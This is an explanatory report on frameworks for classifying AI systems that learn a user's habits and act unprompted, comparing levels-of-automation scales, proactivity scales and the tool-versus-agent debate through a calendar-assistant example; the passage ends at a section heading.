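# Frameworks for AI systems that learn a user's habits and act without being asked

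## What these systems are and how they differ from tools and autonomous agents

Some AI systems record how a particular person works or lives and use that record to help them without being asked. A simple example is a thermostat that warms the house shortly before its owner usually comes home. Recent personal agents do much more. They read email and calendars, and may draft a reply or look for a cheaper internet contract before the user has thought of either. Researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), robotics and AI describe such systems with overlapping but distinct terms, including "adaptive", "proactive" and "mixed-initiative".

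AI systems differ mainly in whether they learn from the individual user and whether they can act without being asked. A system may do both, neither or only one of these. The systems in this report do both.

| | Waits for a request | Can start without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not learn from this user** | Spreadsheet | Scheduled script |
| **Learns from this user** | Personalised search box | Learning thermostat, personal agent |

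A spreadsheet is a plain tool. It works by direct manipulation, meaning it changes something only when the user operates on it. Editing one cell may set off thousands of recalculations, but the user made the edit and wrote the formulas.

A scheduled script, such as one that copies a folder every night at two, runs while its owner sleeps, but it keeps copying the same folder in the same way whatever the owner does. Newer versions are much more capable but still belong in the same cell. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers can set up tasks in ChatGPT Work, the company's product for long assignments, that run when a Gmail message arrives or somebody posts in a Slack channel. A language model might then draft next steps after a client's feedback, but the trigger and the instruction stay as the user set them. Since somebody did ask for these tasks once,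 the second question is best understood as whether anyone requested the particular action at the time it was taken.

A personalised search box learns from what a user has clicked on before and reorders results accordingly, but it does nothing until the user types a query. A learning thermostat learns the household's routine and also acts without being asked, adjusting the temperature ahead of time.

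A system can handle a great deal of personal data without learning anything from it. An assistant that reads today's appointments to answer a question about today only has access to them. It learns from them only if something carries over to the next occasion in a user model, which is the engineers' term for a system's stored estimate of a person's goals, habits, preferences and current state. A system also isn't learning from the user, in this sense, when a company trains its next general model on everybody's conversations. Muse, Meta's personal agent, has separate settings for what it may read for a task and whether conversations may help to improve Meta's models, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026).

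Designers also distinguish an adaptive system, which changes its own behaviour by learning from the user, from an adaptable one, which the user changes through settings. A thermostat is adaptable if the owner programs it for 21 degrees at six o'clock, and adaptive if it learns that time from a month of evenings. The difference matters when the owner changes jobs and needs a different schedule, because people generally know about a setting they made but may have no idea that a learned rule exists.

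### Working alone and starting alone

System autonomy is the extent to which a system's design lets it operate without the user's involvement. A highly autonomous system need not be proactive. For example, a user could ask the ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients, and it would then work through websites on its own computer. In a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, a member of the OpenAI team behind the agent said that users still initiated every task, and described unprompted help as something for the future. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) did describe the agent as "proactively choosing" its tools, but there the word can only mean that the agent picked them without step-by-step instructions.

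ChatGPT Work, which handles longer jobs, also shows that an agent can be autonomous without being proactive. It can spend hours on a complex assignment once the user has handed it over, and OpenAI's later Dots add continuous monitoring in the background (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). An agent that works through the night on a market analysis its user ordered is highly autonomous, but it is not proactive if it would have sat idle without the order.

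A system can also act frequently without being asked yet have almost no autonomy. In October 2026 OpenAI added a beta feature to Codex, its coding product, that suggests the user's next message based on the conversation so far. According to OpenAI, the user can accept the suggestion with the Tab key but must still send it.

The Codex feature does have initiative, which means starting a step in the interaction, whether the user or the system does it. The step can be small and can fall in the middle of a task that the user began. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) compares two recordings of a blind woman searching a blanket for a stain. In one, she worked with a voice agent that received video from a smartphone camera. In the other, made a few moments later, she worked with an experienced sighted helper who was also watching through a phone. She had asked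 for help both times, but only the human helper began new steps because of what came into view. Two fragments with one participant cannot establish how voice agents behave in general, and the researchers treat their findings as local. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows exactly which kind of initiative was missing. The agent could answer questions about the video, but nothing in the picture could prompt it to begin a new step.

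In mixed-initiative interaction, either the user or the system may take the next step, depending on who is better placed to do so. Rudaz and colleagues note that research on it partly overlaps with research on proactivity. Mixed-initiative research focuses on how the user and the system share the lead, while proactivity research focuses on whether the system should ever take the lead unprompted.

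### What counts as proactive

Organisational psychologists define proactivity in employees as self-initiated, future-oriented behaviour that aims to change something, either to improve a situation or to prevent a problem. Product announcements often use "proactive" to mean little more than that the software sent the first message. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, a proposal for a research workshop, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) start from the psychologists' definition and complain that writers apply the label far too freely. Systems that send reminders or recommend content are often called proactive, although they work quite differently from systems that anticipate a user's goals and act on them.

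A weekly reminder to put out the bins illustrates the complaint. It goes off without a new request and concerns the near future, but the user chose both its time and its message, so the software has anticipated nothing. If a public holiday moves the collection to Thursday, the reminder will still go off on Tuesday. A system that checked the council's timetable and moved the reminder would come much closer to what the psychologists meant.

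The complaint seems fair, but the line is hard to draw. The paper's own examples of proactive systems include fitness wearables that recommend a change of activity and navigation systems that suggest a route before congestion builds up, so making recommendations cannot by itself disqualify a system. A recommendation is presumably proactive if the system has forecast something about the user's situation and makes the suggestion to change the outcome. The navigation example also shows that a system can be proactive without learning about its user, since it can predict a jam from traffic data and needs no information about the driver except the destination.

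The definition is also difficult to transfer from employees to software. Zargham and colleagues stress that proactivity in the psychological tradition involves intentionally influencing future conditions, and intention is hard to identify in a device such as a thermostat. However, a designer can check which prediction triggered an action and what outcome the action was meant to change. For practical purposes, then, a proactive system is one that prepares, suggests or does something in anticipation of a need, without a specific request. This standard is looser than the psychologists' because it includes a single well-timed suggestion with no persistence behind it, but it still excludes an alarm clock.

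### The system's autonomy and the user's

Texts on these systems often conflate two senses of "autonomy". System autonomy is a property of a design, while personal autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their life by reasons and values they accept as their own. Philosophers disagree about what personal autonomy requires, but every account attributes it to the person.

An assistant can gain autonomy without taking any from its user, which is easy to miss when the two senses of the word are confused. Someone who lets software file all their invoices unsupervised, and spends the hours saved on work they care about, has very likely lost no personal autonomy. Conversely, a system with hardly any autonomy, which only chooses the three messages at the top of the screen each morning, may over some years have a real influence on what its user pays attention to. Rudaz and colleagues raise a related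 worry at the end of their study, that whoever initiates a new action in a joint task also imposes a view of what is relevant and worth attending to. They doubt whether voice agents should reproduce everything that human helpers do in this respect.

User control is the user's practical power to see, steer, stop and undo what the system does. One can check it feature by feature, by asking whether there is a log, whether there is a stop button, and whether the undo command works after an email has gone out. Zargham and colleagues report that users typically want to keep control and prefer a low level of proactivity at first, which can rise as they get to know the system. For this they cite a 2008 study of trust in adaptive agents, which long predates agents that can shop. Good controls protect personal autonomy to some extent, but a user who approves every action may still end up with a week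 they would not have chosen.

### What the current products do

Companies justify unrequested help by pointing to the limits of chatbots. When OpenAI released Pulse in September 2025, it argued that a chatbot can only help with what its user knows to ask for and always leaves the next step to the user. Fidji Simo of OpenAI made the same argument in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* and added that the user's feedback would shape what the product does. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has since said that most people do not know how to use AI systems well. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees proactive AI as the next big phase* offers an unkind interpretation, that OpenAI wants AI to act on its own because people will not learn to use it well.

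Pulse is a cautious product that learns about the user and starts work unasked, but only prepares material and makes suggestions. Each night ChatGPT goes through the user's chat history, stored memories and feedback, researches what seems relevant, and presents the results the next day as a set of cards. If users connect Gmail and Google Calendar, a card might contain a draft meeting agenda or a reminder to buy a birthday present. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) acknowledges that Pulse can get things wrong, for example by offering tips for a project the user has already finished. Pulse is adaptable as well as adaptive, since users can request topics for the following day. Many of the college students who tried it early began to find it useful only once they had told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. This is OpenAI's informal observation, reported without numbers, but it suggests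 that Pulse's usefulness did not come from inference from past chats alone. Pulse began as a mobile-only preview for Pro subscribers, with the cheaper Plus plan to follow.

Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, can do much more. Each one runs on a separate machine in the cloud, where it can browse the web, and OpenAI's plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. In one demonstration that Keverenge describes, a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot prepares the order and waits for approval. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy and, if the user agrees, starts a refund request. Dots also take on goals that the user sets, so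 a single Dot may do both assigned and unrequested work. Since 2 December 2026 they have been available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans, including in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, which were not part of the consumer launch. They are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise.

Anthropic's Claude Duet is for professionals and small business owners. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items across the user's connected apps. It monitors those apps during the day and sends a message only when something needs attention. It also carries out tasks on request, and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) attributes Duet's usefulness to judgment about what needs the user and what can wait. In any such product, some of that judgment may not be personal, because a good general model will rank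 a tax deadline above a newsletter for anybody. Only the part of the ranking that changes with the user's record counts as learning from the user. Anthropic opened Duet on 21 October 2026 as a research preview with a waitlist, starting with US subscribers to its Pro and Max plans.

Muse is the hardest of the four to classify. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, in the UK in late November and in the EU on 7 December. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it is for adults only and free for most tasks, with paid plans for heavier use. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) points out that it can access emails, logins and calendar events, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) advertises it for jobs such as finding, in Milan, the clothes from a user's saved Reels (short videos on Meta's services). But according to Faisal, the user usually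 says what needs doing first, then reviews the output and lets Muse act. By that description, Muse is an autonomous agent with a good deal of personal data, and whether it is also proactive depends on what it does between requests. Neither the products' marketing nor the fact that reviewers compare them with one another is enough to classify them.

### A calendar with eighteen refusals

A small example raises most of the design decisions these products involve. A calendar assistant has a record of its user declining 18 of the last 20 invitations for a Friday afternoon. The user has never given it any instructions about Fridays. Now a new invitation arrives for three o'clock this Friday.

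The same calendar could fall into any of the four cells. A plain calendar only shows the invitation. If the user has written a rule such as "decline everything after noon on Fridays", the calendar would decline without being asked again, but it would not have learned anything. A calendar that learns but waits might put the "decline" button first once the user opens the invitation. The assistant in the example has learned the pattern itself and can act on it before the user has looked.

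A system that predicts its user will decline an invitation has three options. It can leave the invitation in the inbox, draft a refusal for the user to send, edit or discard, or send the refusal itself. If it sends the refusal, the person who issued the invitation may learn of the decision before the user knows there was one to make. These options differ in intervention depth, which is how far the system goes by itself, from preparing material to suggesting it to executing it. Drafting and sending are equally proactive, because the same prediction prompts both and nobody requested either. They differ in system autonomy and in how much control the user has before the refusal goes out.

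At 90 percent, the record is strong by the standards of such systems. But it contains only what the user did, not the reasons, and it includes two Fridays when the user said yes.

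## Placing a system on scales of autonomy and initiative

A system can leave the Friday invitation in the inbox, draft a refusal or send one. Engineers have been dividing this range of autonomy into steps since the 1970s. The best-known division comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied how people could operate the arms and sensors of remote underwater vehicles with a computer's help. Nobody at the time knew how to build a robot that could do such work alone, so Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways of splitting it between the operator and the computer. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

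### Ten levels from manual to automatic

Most later writers use a shortened version of the list from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Here it is with the Friday invitation as the example.

| Level | The computer's part | What the calendar would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Shows the invitation |
| 2 | Lays out every option | Lists every possible reply and every free slot |
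| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Offers "decline" and "propose Monday" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends declining |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the user approves | Drafts a refusal and sends it after a click |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Gives notice that it will decline at noon |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Declines and tells the user |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Declines and keeps a log |
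| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it so decides | Declines and mentions only the refusals it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the user | Runs the diary by itself |

A system that learns habits is most useful in the middle of this list. At level 2 the calendar shows every option, which requires no knowledge of the user. The user model starts to matter at level 3, where the calendar leaves some options out, and at level 4 it leaves out all but one. At both of these levels the user still sends the reply by hand. At level 5 the calendar sends it, but only after the user agrees.

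The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the user does nothing. If the user spends the day on a plane, a level 5 system leaves the meeting invitation unanswered, while a level 6 system declines it. A veto works only if the user sees the notice in time, so a two-hour window during a flight amounts to level 7. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), reports that the list lacks an important step between levels 6 and 7, which he and his colleagues added as level 6.5. In the calendar example, a notice that appears as the refusal goes out falls between the two levels, because it comes earlier than a report after the fact but leaves no time for a veto.

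At level 7, the calendar always notifies the user that it has declined an invitation, and the user may still have time to apologise and accept. At level 8, the user finds out only by checking a log, and at level 9 the calendar also selects which refusals to report.

Researchers have mostly built systems for shared work near the low end of the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on software that explores data together with a person, and finds only five of the ten levels in use. In 20 of the papers, the software offers a few options. The most automated systems act and then inform the user. One reviewed system has modules at different levels, which suggests that levels apply to individual features rather than whole products. For example, a calendar could decline spam invitations at level 8 and ask about everything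 else at level 5.

The shortened list dropped a detail that matters for unrequested help. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-page table in the 1978 report, with separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's. The table covered "a single elemental decisive step", not a whole job. Only the human could request options, and only the computer could report back. Johnson and colleagues infer that the levels assume a human who starts the activity and then has a duty to monitor it.

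The top level seems to have been the exception. In the paraphrase of the original steps in Designing Buildings' *Automation*, the computer acts at level 9 when told to, and at level 10 if it decides that the task should be done at all. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) similarly says that the computer makes and carries out a decision "if it feels it should". On that reading, a computer that starts by itself appears only at the top of the scale, where it is also free not to report what it did. A calendar that declines invitations based on its own predictions and reports every refusal therefore doesn't fit properly anywhere on the scale.

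Other versions of the scale introduce initiative at a lower level. In the revised list on PetroWiki, an oil-industry encyclopedia, the human asks for options at level 2 and the computer offers them at level 3. Two careful assessors can therefore give the same calendar feature different numbers because they used different lists.

### Rating four functions separately

In the same paper, Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the single score with four. A designer separately rates how far a system automates acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting on the decision. The calendar assistant automatically gathers invitations and past replies and works out that its user rarely accepts anything on a Friday. The version that drafts a refusal and the version that sends one acquire and analyse information in the same way, but differ in who makes the final decision and whether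 the action waits for the user.

Four ratings distinguish systems that a single number would group together. The nightly folder script acts without help but analyses nothing, while ChatGPT's Pulse automates a lot of gathering and analysis but leaves the user to act. Both could accurately be called "semi-automatic", but that label would not show how they differ.

Automated gathering and analysis may not be harmless, even though the person still decides. Johnson and colleagues argue that if a computer filters the options, and the person has no other way of finding out what they were, it is no longer obvious which of them holds the power. For example, if the calendar moved Friday invitations to a folder that its user never opens, a colleague waiting for an answer could hardly tell this apart from the calendar declining them.

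It is less clear whether these ratings help a designer choose a design. In an experiment on a dynamic control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people and system did worse when they generated options together than when either generated them alone. Automating the choice among options lowered the operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but performance rose only slightly. This supports rating functions separately, because the effect depended on which function the computer took over. The poor result for generating options together also counts against the assumption that sharing a function is a safe compromise. It is an open question how far these findings apply to a diary, where a decision can wait a few hours.

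Jamieson and Skraaning question whether frameworks of this kind predict anything of value for design. Writing about human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), they describe the frameworks as suffering "a crisis of confidence". *Modeling Human–System Interaction* partly defends them on the grounds that Sheridan and Verplank never intended their levels as design guidance. If so, a level is better used to describe a design than to justify it.

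### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role a design leaves to the user, and specifies the controls the designer must provide at each level.

| Level and role | How the work divides | Controls the design must include |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps when called on, or suggests and waits | Invocation or approval before any action |
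| L2, collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can edit or take over the agent's work | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress |
| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and consults the user on preferences and expertise | Ways to give fuller feedback than yes or no |
| L4, approver | The agent turns to the user only when it cannot continue or needs a sign-off | Approval for consequential actions, with conditions the user can set |
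| L5, observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch |

To show that the levels are a matter of design, Feng and colleagues hold the model, the tools and the computer constant and vary only the user's role. In each case, the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search queries. At L2, the user and the agent divide the work, and when the agent meets a paywall, the user decides whether the article is worth getting. At L3, the agent writes the plan and revises it after the user's comments, but the user cannot take over the work directly. At L4, the agent shows its plan only for information and chooses a format for the report before asking the user to confirm it, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the report should achieve. At L5, the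 agent delivers a finished report.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability and agency, which people often confuse with it. Capability is how well an agent performs, usually on benchmarks. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple enough. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" is meant loosely enough to include software. In practice, agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. One that has a browser and a file system but regularly asks for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

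The distinction is useful because it gives a designer separate things to change. Taking away the calendar assistant's permission to send email reduces its agency. Requiring the user to click before it declines each invitation reduces its autonomy, and predicting more accurately which invitations the user will decline improves its capability. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) use the words differently in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers. They connect agency mainly with intentionally initiating an action and use "control" for the means of carrying it out, so their "agency" is much closer to initiative than to a set of tools.

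Feng and colleagues' scheme is hard to apply when nobody has asked for anything. They define the user as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services. When the calendar assistant drafts a refusal unprompted, its owner has issued no such request. The only request is the colleague's invitation, and it would be absurd to call the colleague the user. The definition would work if switching the assistant on counted as the owner's initial request, but then every later action would count as requested.

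The worked example cannot reveal this problem because it uses the same request at all five levels. The proposed test for assigning a level has the same limitation. An assessor gives the agent a task and increases the user's involvement until the agent succeeds, so someone must choose the task beforehand.

An agent's level of autonomy does not determine whether it or the user initiates a task, so initiative needs a separate scale. According to Feng and colleagues, even an L1 agent may proactively suggest an action, provided that it waits for approval before executing it. An L5 agent may do nothing until somebody gives it an assignment.

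### From reacting to noticing

Coding agents show why the missing axis matters in practice. They can already edit whole repositories with little supervision, but Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, argue that this leaves open whether an agent can judge when work should begin. They treat autonomy as working alone and proactivity as starting alone, and their scale of proactivity has three levels:

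- **Reactive.** The agent runs only when the developer starts an interaction.
- **Scheduled.** The agent runs at set times or after predefined events. It may filter or rank what it finds, but it does not learn when this developer would want an interruption.
- **Situation-Aware.** The agent monitors events continuously, weighs the benefit of speaking up against the cost of interrupting, counts silence as one of its options, and adjusts to the developer's responses.

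In one of their examples, a payment provider is about to retire an old version of its programming interface. At first the warning appears only in a release note, no tests are failing, and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident, so the agent should say nothing. Later the developer starts changing the checkout code, a ticket turns out to depend on the old interface, and a team chat confirms that the migration will happen this week. Now the agent should notify the developer. A scheduled agent might have found the same release note, but it would have reported it at a preset time.

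Bui and Evangelopoulos use these levels to compare five deployed coding agents. They place Cursor Background Agents at the reactive level and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Google's Jules, Cursor Automations and Claude Code Routines at the scheduled level. They found no deployed agent whose documentation describes a meaningful calculation of interruption cost or an explicit option to stay silent. LangChain's Ambient Agents reach the top level, but only as a reference architecture. The comparison rests on public documents and includes no measurements, so an undocumented feature would count as missing. Both researchers work at Google Labs, but they place Google's own product no higher than three of its rivals, which makes the comparison more credible.

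The argument for separating proactivity from autonomy is convincing. The three-level scale is less so, because its top level bundles several properties that can occur separately. A learning thermostat monitors the house all day and adapts to its owner, but it doesn't need to consider how disruptive an interruption would be if it never interrupts. Pulse learns from feedback but still runs on a nightly schedule. Bui and Evangelopoulos recognise that products outside software development already have some of these properties. When a product doesn't fit a level, their underlying criteria are more informative. These are whether the system considers how disruptive an interruption would be, whether it can deliberately stay silent, and whether the user's responses change what it does next time.

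### Two axes instead of one

Another objection to one-dimensional scales is that they imply more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020) calls Sheridan and Verplank's levels "mind-limiting" for this reason in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, and he sees the same unnecessary trade-off in the six levels that the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. He proposes putting human control and automation on separate axes and aiming for high levels of both.

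The extra axis distinguishes between two calendars that both decline meetings automatically. One holds each refusal for an hour before sending it, shows the past replies it was based on, and lets the user switch off the Friday rule. The other sends refusals immediately and keeps no record. They automate about the same amount of work, but the first gives its user far more control. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports that critics find the usual examples of this approach, such as digital cameras and satellite navigation, too simple to represent demanding mental work. The criticism has some force, because a photographer sees at once that a picture is too dark, whereas someone whose calendar has declined a meeting may not learn for weeks what they missed.

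Shneiderman's axes also leave out initiative. McCarthy quotes a formula for the human's part from later work by Shneiderman and Mica Endsley: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". Here the person starts the action. A calendar that acts on its own skips the preview and selection, unless its user approved the rule in advance. When it skips them, the user can control the action only by stopping or reversing it once it is under way.

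In *The Design of Implicit Interactions* (2008), Wendy Ju and Larry Leifer classify interactions by initiative and attention. They define implicit interactions as exchanges that occur without the user's explicit request or awareness, such as a door opening for somebody walking towards it. On the initiative axis, an exchange is "reactive" if the user starts it and "proactive" if the system does. The attention axis runs from the foreground, where the user must concentrate on the exchange, to the background. The calendar can operate in all four combinations of initiative and attention.

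| | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|
| **The user starts** | The user opens the invitation and writes a refusal | The user clicks "decline" and the calendar frees the slot on every device |
| **The system starts** | A pop-up asks whether to decline | The calendar leaves a draft in a folder, or sends the refusal silently |

Of the frameworks considered here, this one best describes how it feels to receive unrequested help. A correct suggestion can still be a nuisance if it pops up while the user is in the middle of a sentence. But the bottom right cell contains both a draft that nobody ever has to open and a refusal that has already reached a colleague, which require equally little attention but have very different consequences. Requiring little attention can also be a drawback when the system is wrong, because the user is less likely to notice.

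### What a level leaves out

Johnson and colleagues prefer several task-specific dimensions to a single scale, but adding axes meets only part of their objection. Their main complaint is that all such levels measure how independent a machine is, whereas the success of joint work depends on what the person and the machine need from each other. Their alternative, coactive design, takes interdependence as its basic unit.

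They first split autonomy into self-sufficiency, the ability to do something without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine at level 6 of the ten is fully self-sufficient if it can do the whole task, but it may have no self-directedness because it works entirely at the human's direction, even though its level may make it look half autonomous. Johnson and colleagues also point out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its job is defined narrowly enough. For example, the calendar assistant can be fully autonomous at declining Friday invitations but very bad at planning a week.

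Level 6 also shows that a level can involve hidden work for the human. In the original description, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", so the human has to watch while the computer prepares to act. Yet the accompanying list of functions contains no command to stop.

To find such gaps, Johnson and colleagues go through an activity step by step and write down what each side depends on the other for. Some dependencies are hard, in the sense that the work cannot proceed without them. Others are soft, and merely make the work go better, such as a teammate's remark that they are running late. An analysis of the calendar that drafts refusals might look like this:

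| Step | What the user needs from the calendar | What the calendar needs from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a reply | The reason for the suggestion and how confident the prediction is | Whether the reason for keeping Fridays free still holds |
| Approving it | A clear view of who will receive what | A click, or a correction |
| After sending | Confirmation, and word of any reply | Word that the refusal was a mistake |

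Only the click is a hard dependency, meaning the refusal can't be sent without it. A designer who knew only that the feature was "level 5" would build the button and might forget the other dependencies. For example, a warning that the invitation comes from the user's new manager may be the most useful thing the calendar could contribute, even though it isn't needed to send a refusal.

The argument for levels is that a buyer cannot compare twenty products using a table like this one, and a regulator cannot easily write it into a rule. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents, and assessors would know to examine long-term planning in an L4 or L5 agent and the timing of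 requests for feedback in an L2 or L3 agent. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* uses levels more modestly, advising companies new to an AI technology to start low on the scale.

Levels do seem worth keeping for these purposes, with some caution about what a certificate would guarantee. Feng and colleagues note that an agent needing one simple approval may be about as risky as an agent needing none. Their proposal also requires a developer to renew the certificate when the agent's specifications or environment change. But a calendar that learns could move from asking to acting because its user model had changed over a few months, while its software, tools and surroundings stayed the same. A certificate for such a system would have to state whether the user model counts as part of the specification, or cap what the calendar may do regardless of its confidence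 level.

### The calendar assistant on every scale

The table below classifies two versions of the assistant. Both start when an invitation arrives and predict from the user's past replies that the user will decline. One drafts the refusal and waits for the user to click before sending it, while the other sends it and always tells the user afterwards.

| Scale | Drafts and waits | Sends, then reports |
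|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, shortened list | 5 | 7 |
| Ten levels, 1978 version | 5, except that no human asked for options | 7 for reporting, 10 for choosing whether to act |
| Four functions | Gathering and analysis automatic; decision and action wait for the user | All four automatic |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 or L4 | L4 if the user can set conditions for approval; L5 with only a log and an off switch |
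| Shneiderman | Moderate automation, high control | High automation; control depends on delay and undo |
| Ju and Leifer | Proactive; foreground or background, depending on how the draft appears | Proactive; background until the report |
| Bui and Evangelopoulos | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| Coactive design | No score; the user needs reasons before the click | No score; the user needs the report in time to repair a mistake |

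Oddly, the drafting version fits both L1 (the user as operator) and L4 (the user as approver) in Feng and colleagues' scheme. These roles differ mainly in whether the user or the system plans the work, and replying to one invitation takes almost no planning. The system suggests a reply and the user clicks to accept it, which both roles allow. The scheme works much better for a research report than for the small, frequent decisions that habit-learning systems tend to take over.

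Bui and Evangelopoulos's scale gives both versions the same rating, although a colleague would care a great deal which one was running. The scale measures how an agent starts acting, and an incoming invitation triggers both versions. Each has learned what its user declines, but neither has learned when its user would rather not hear from it. With that ability, both would move towards the top level, even though they would handle the invitation as before.

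The 1978 version of the ten levels has the opposite problem with the system that sends replies, which always reports what it did, as at level 7, but also decides whether to act, as at level 10. Quoting either number alone would be misleading. For a design review, it is safer to write out who or what starts the action, what happens if the user does nothing, and how the user finds out. For the system that only drafts replies, the description would be "An incoming invitation starts it, nothing is sent unless the user clicks, and the draft appears in the inbox."

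The scales describe how the assistant and its user divide the work, not how accurate the assistant's predictions are. All of these ratings would stay the same if the user had declined 11 of the last 20 Friday invitations instead of 18, even though the prediction would be less reliable.

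## Describing the relationship: tool, assistant, partner or part of the mind

Two designers may agree that the calendar assistant belongs at level 5 and still build it differently because one thinks of it as a tool and the other as a colleague. The first will put most of the effort into the controls, while the second will focus on how the software should explain its actions and when it should notify the user. A system that learns habits and acts unasked doesn't fit neatly into most of the available descriptions, which either date from a time when software waited for commands or borrow from people and animals, who have interests of their own.

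### Tool or assistant

In 1997 the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated twice in public whether software should act on its users' behalf. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) sets out positions that designers still take. Shneiderman wanted software that people can understand and predict, so that they feel in control and are willing to take responsibility for what they do with it. His examples were displays that put thousands of items on the screen at once. One plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials took to decide on their treatment. His team took some odd lines in the plot for a bug until they clicked on them and found the results of a set of drug busts in one county. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like that.

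A current AI model might well find the cluster, so that part of his case is weaker now. His argument about responsibility has held up better. During one debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague was photographing the event with it, and most of the pictures came out blurred because he didn't know that the camera focused only on the centre of the frame. Although the camera had taken over only one small decision, Shneiderman later divided the blame among himself, for not explaining the camera; the photographer; and perhaps the manufacturer, for giving too little feedback.

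Shneiderman has since adopted the term "AI-infused supertools" for software that is very powerful but still predictable and under its user's control. McCarthy quotes another defender of the tool view, Sarkar, who points out that nobody speaks of a collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer. The tool view leads designers back to Shneiderman and Endsley's preview-first formula.

Shneiderman conceded during the debate that adaptive software is acceptable as long as the adaptation happens out of sight and doesn't affect what the user can predict. For example, a computer constantly rearranges where it stores files on a disk, but a file still opens when its owner clicks on it. A habit-learning system has difficulty meeting this condition. When the calendar assistant adapts, it changes whether a colleague receives a yes or a no, which is what the user would want to predict.

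Maes described a software agent as a program that knows a user's habits, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and follows the user's interests as they change. Her systems learned those habits partly by watching the user. She thought people would have to delegate because they had too much to keep track of and little training in using computers. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she would still want somebody else to repair it. But she didn't think agents would replace direct manipulation. Her agent was more like someone looking over the user's shoulder who notices a habit and offers to automate it, and the user could always bypass it.

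The car mechanic comparison supports less of her case than it seems to, because people ask a mechanic to fix their car. A mechanic who repaired cars without being asked would have a very different relationship with their owners. One of her own systems, Kasbah, also started from a request. A user selling a second-hand CD would tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months. Her defence of unrequested help relied more on low stakes. She had deliberately chosen problems where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending a dull web page. Wrongly declining a meeting does more harm, some of it to a colleague who never chose to use the agent.

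A butler is a better model for unrequested help, since butlers routinely act without being asked. In the late 1990s, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research modeled a program called LookOut on a courteous butler. LookOut read the email its user had open and offered to add any meeting mentioned in it to the calendar. To be courteous, such software should wait for a suitable moment, withdraw if the user ignores it, and act on its own only when the likely benefit justifies it. Horvitz turned this last condition into a formal decision rule.

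However, a human butler knows far more about his employer than her past behaviour. If she turned down 18 Friday invitations, he would probably know that she collects her daughter from school that day, and he would notice when the daughter left for university. The calendar has only a record of the refusals. If a design team makes it act like a butler without giving it a butler's knowledge, users may trust it with more than it can handle.

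### Partner or animal

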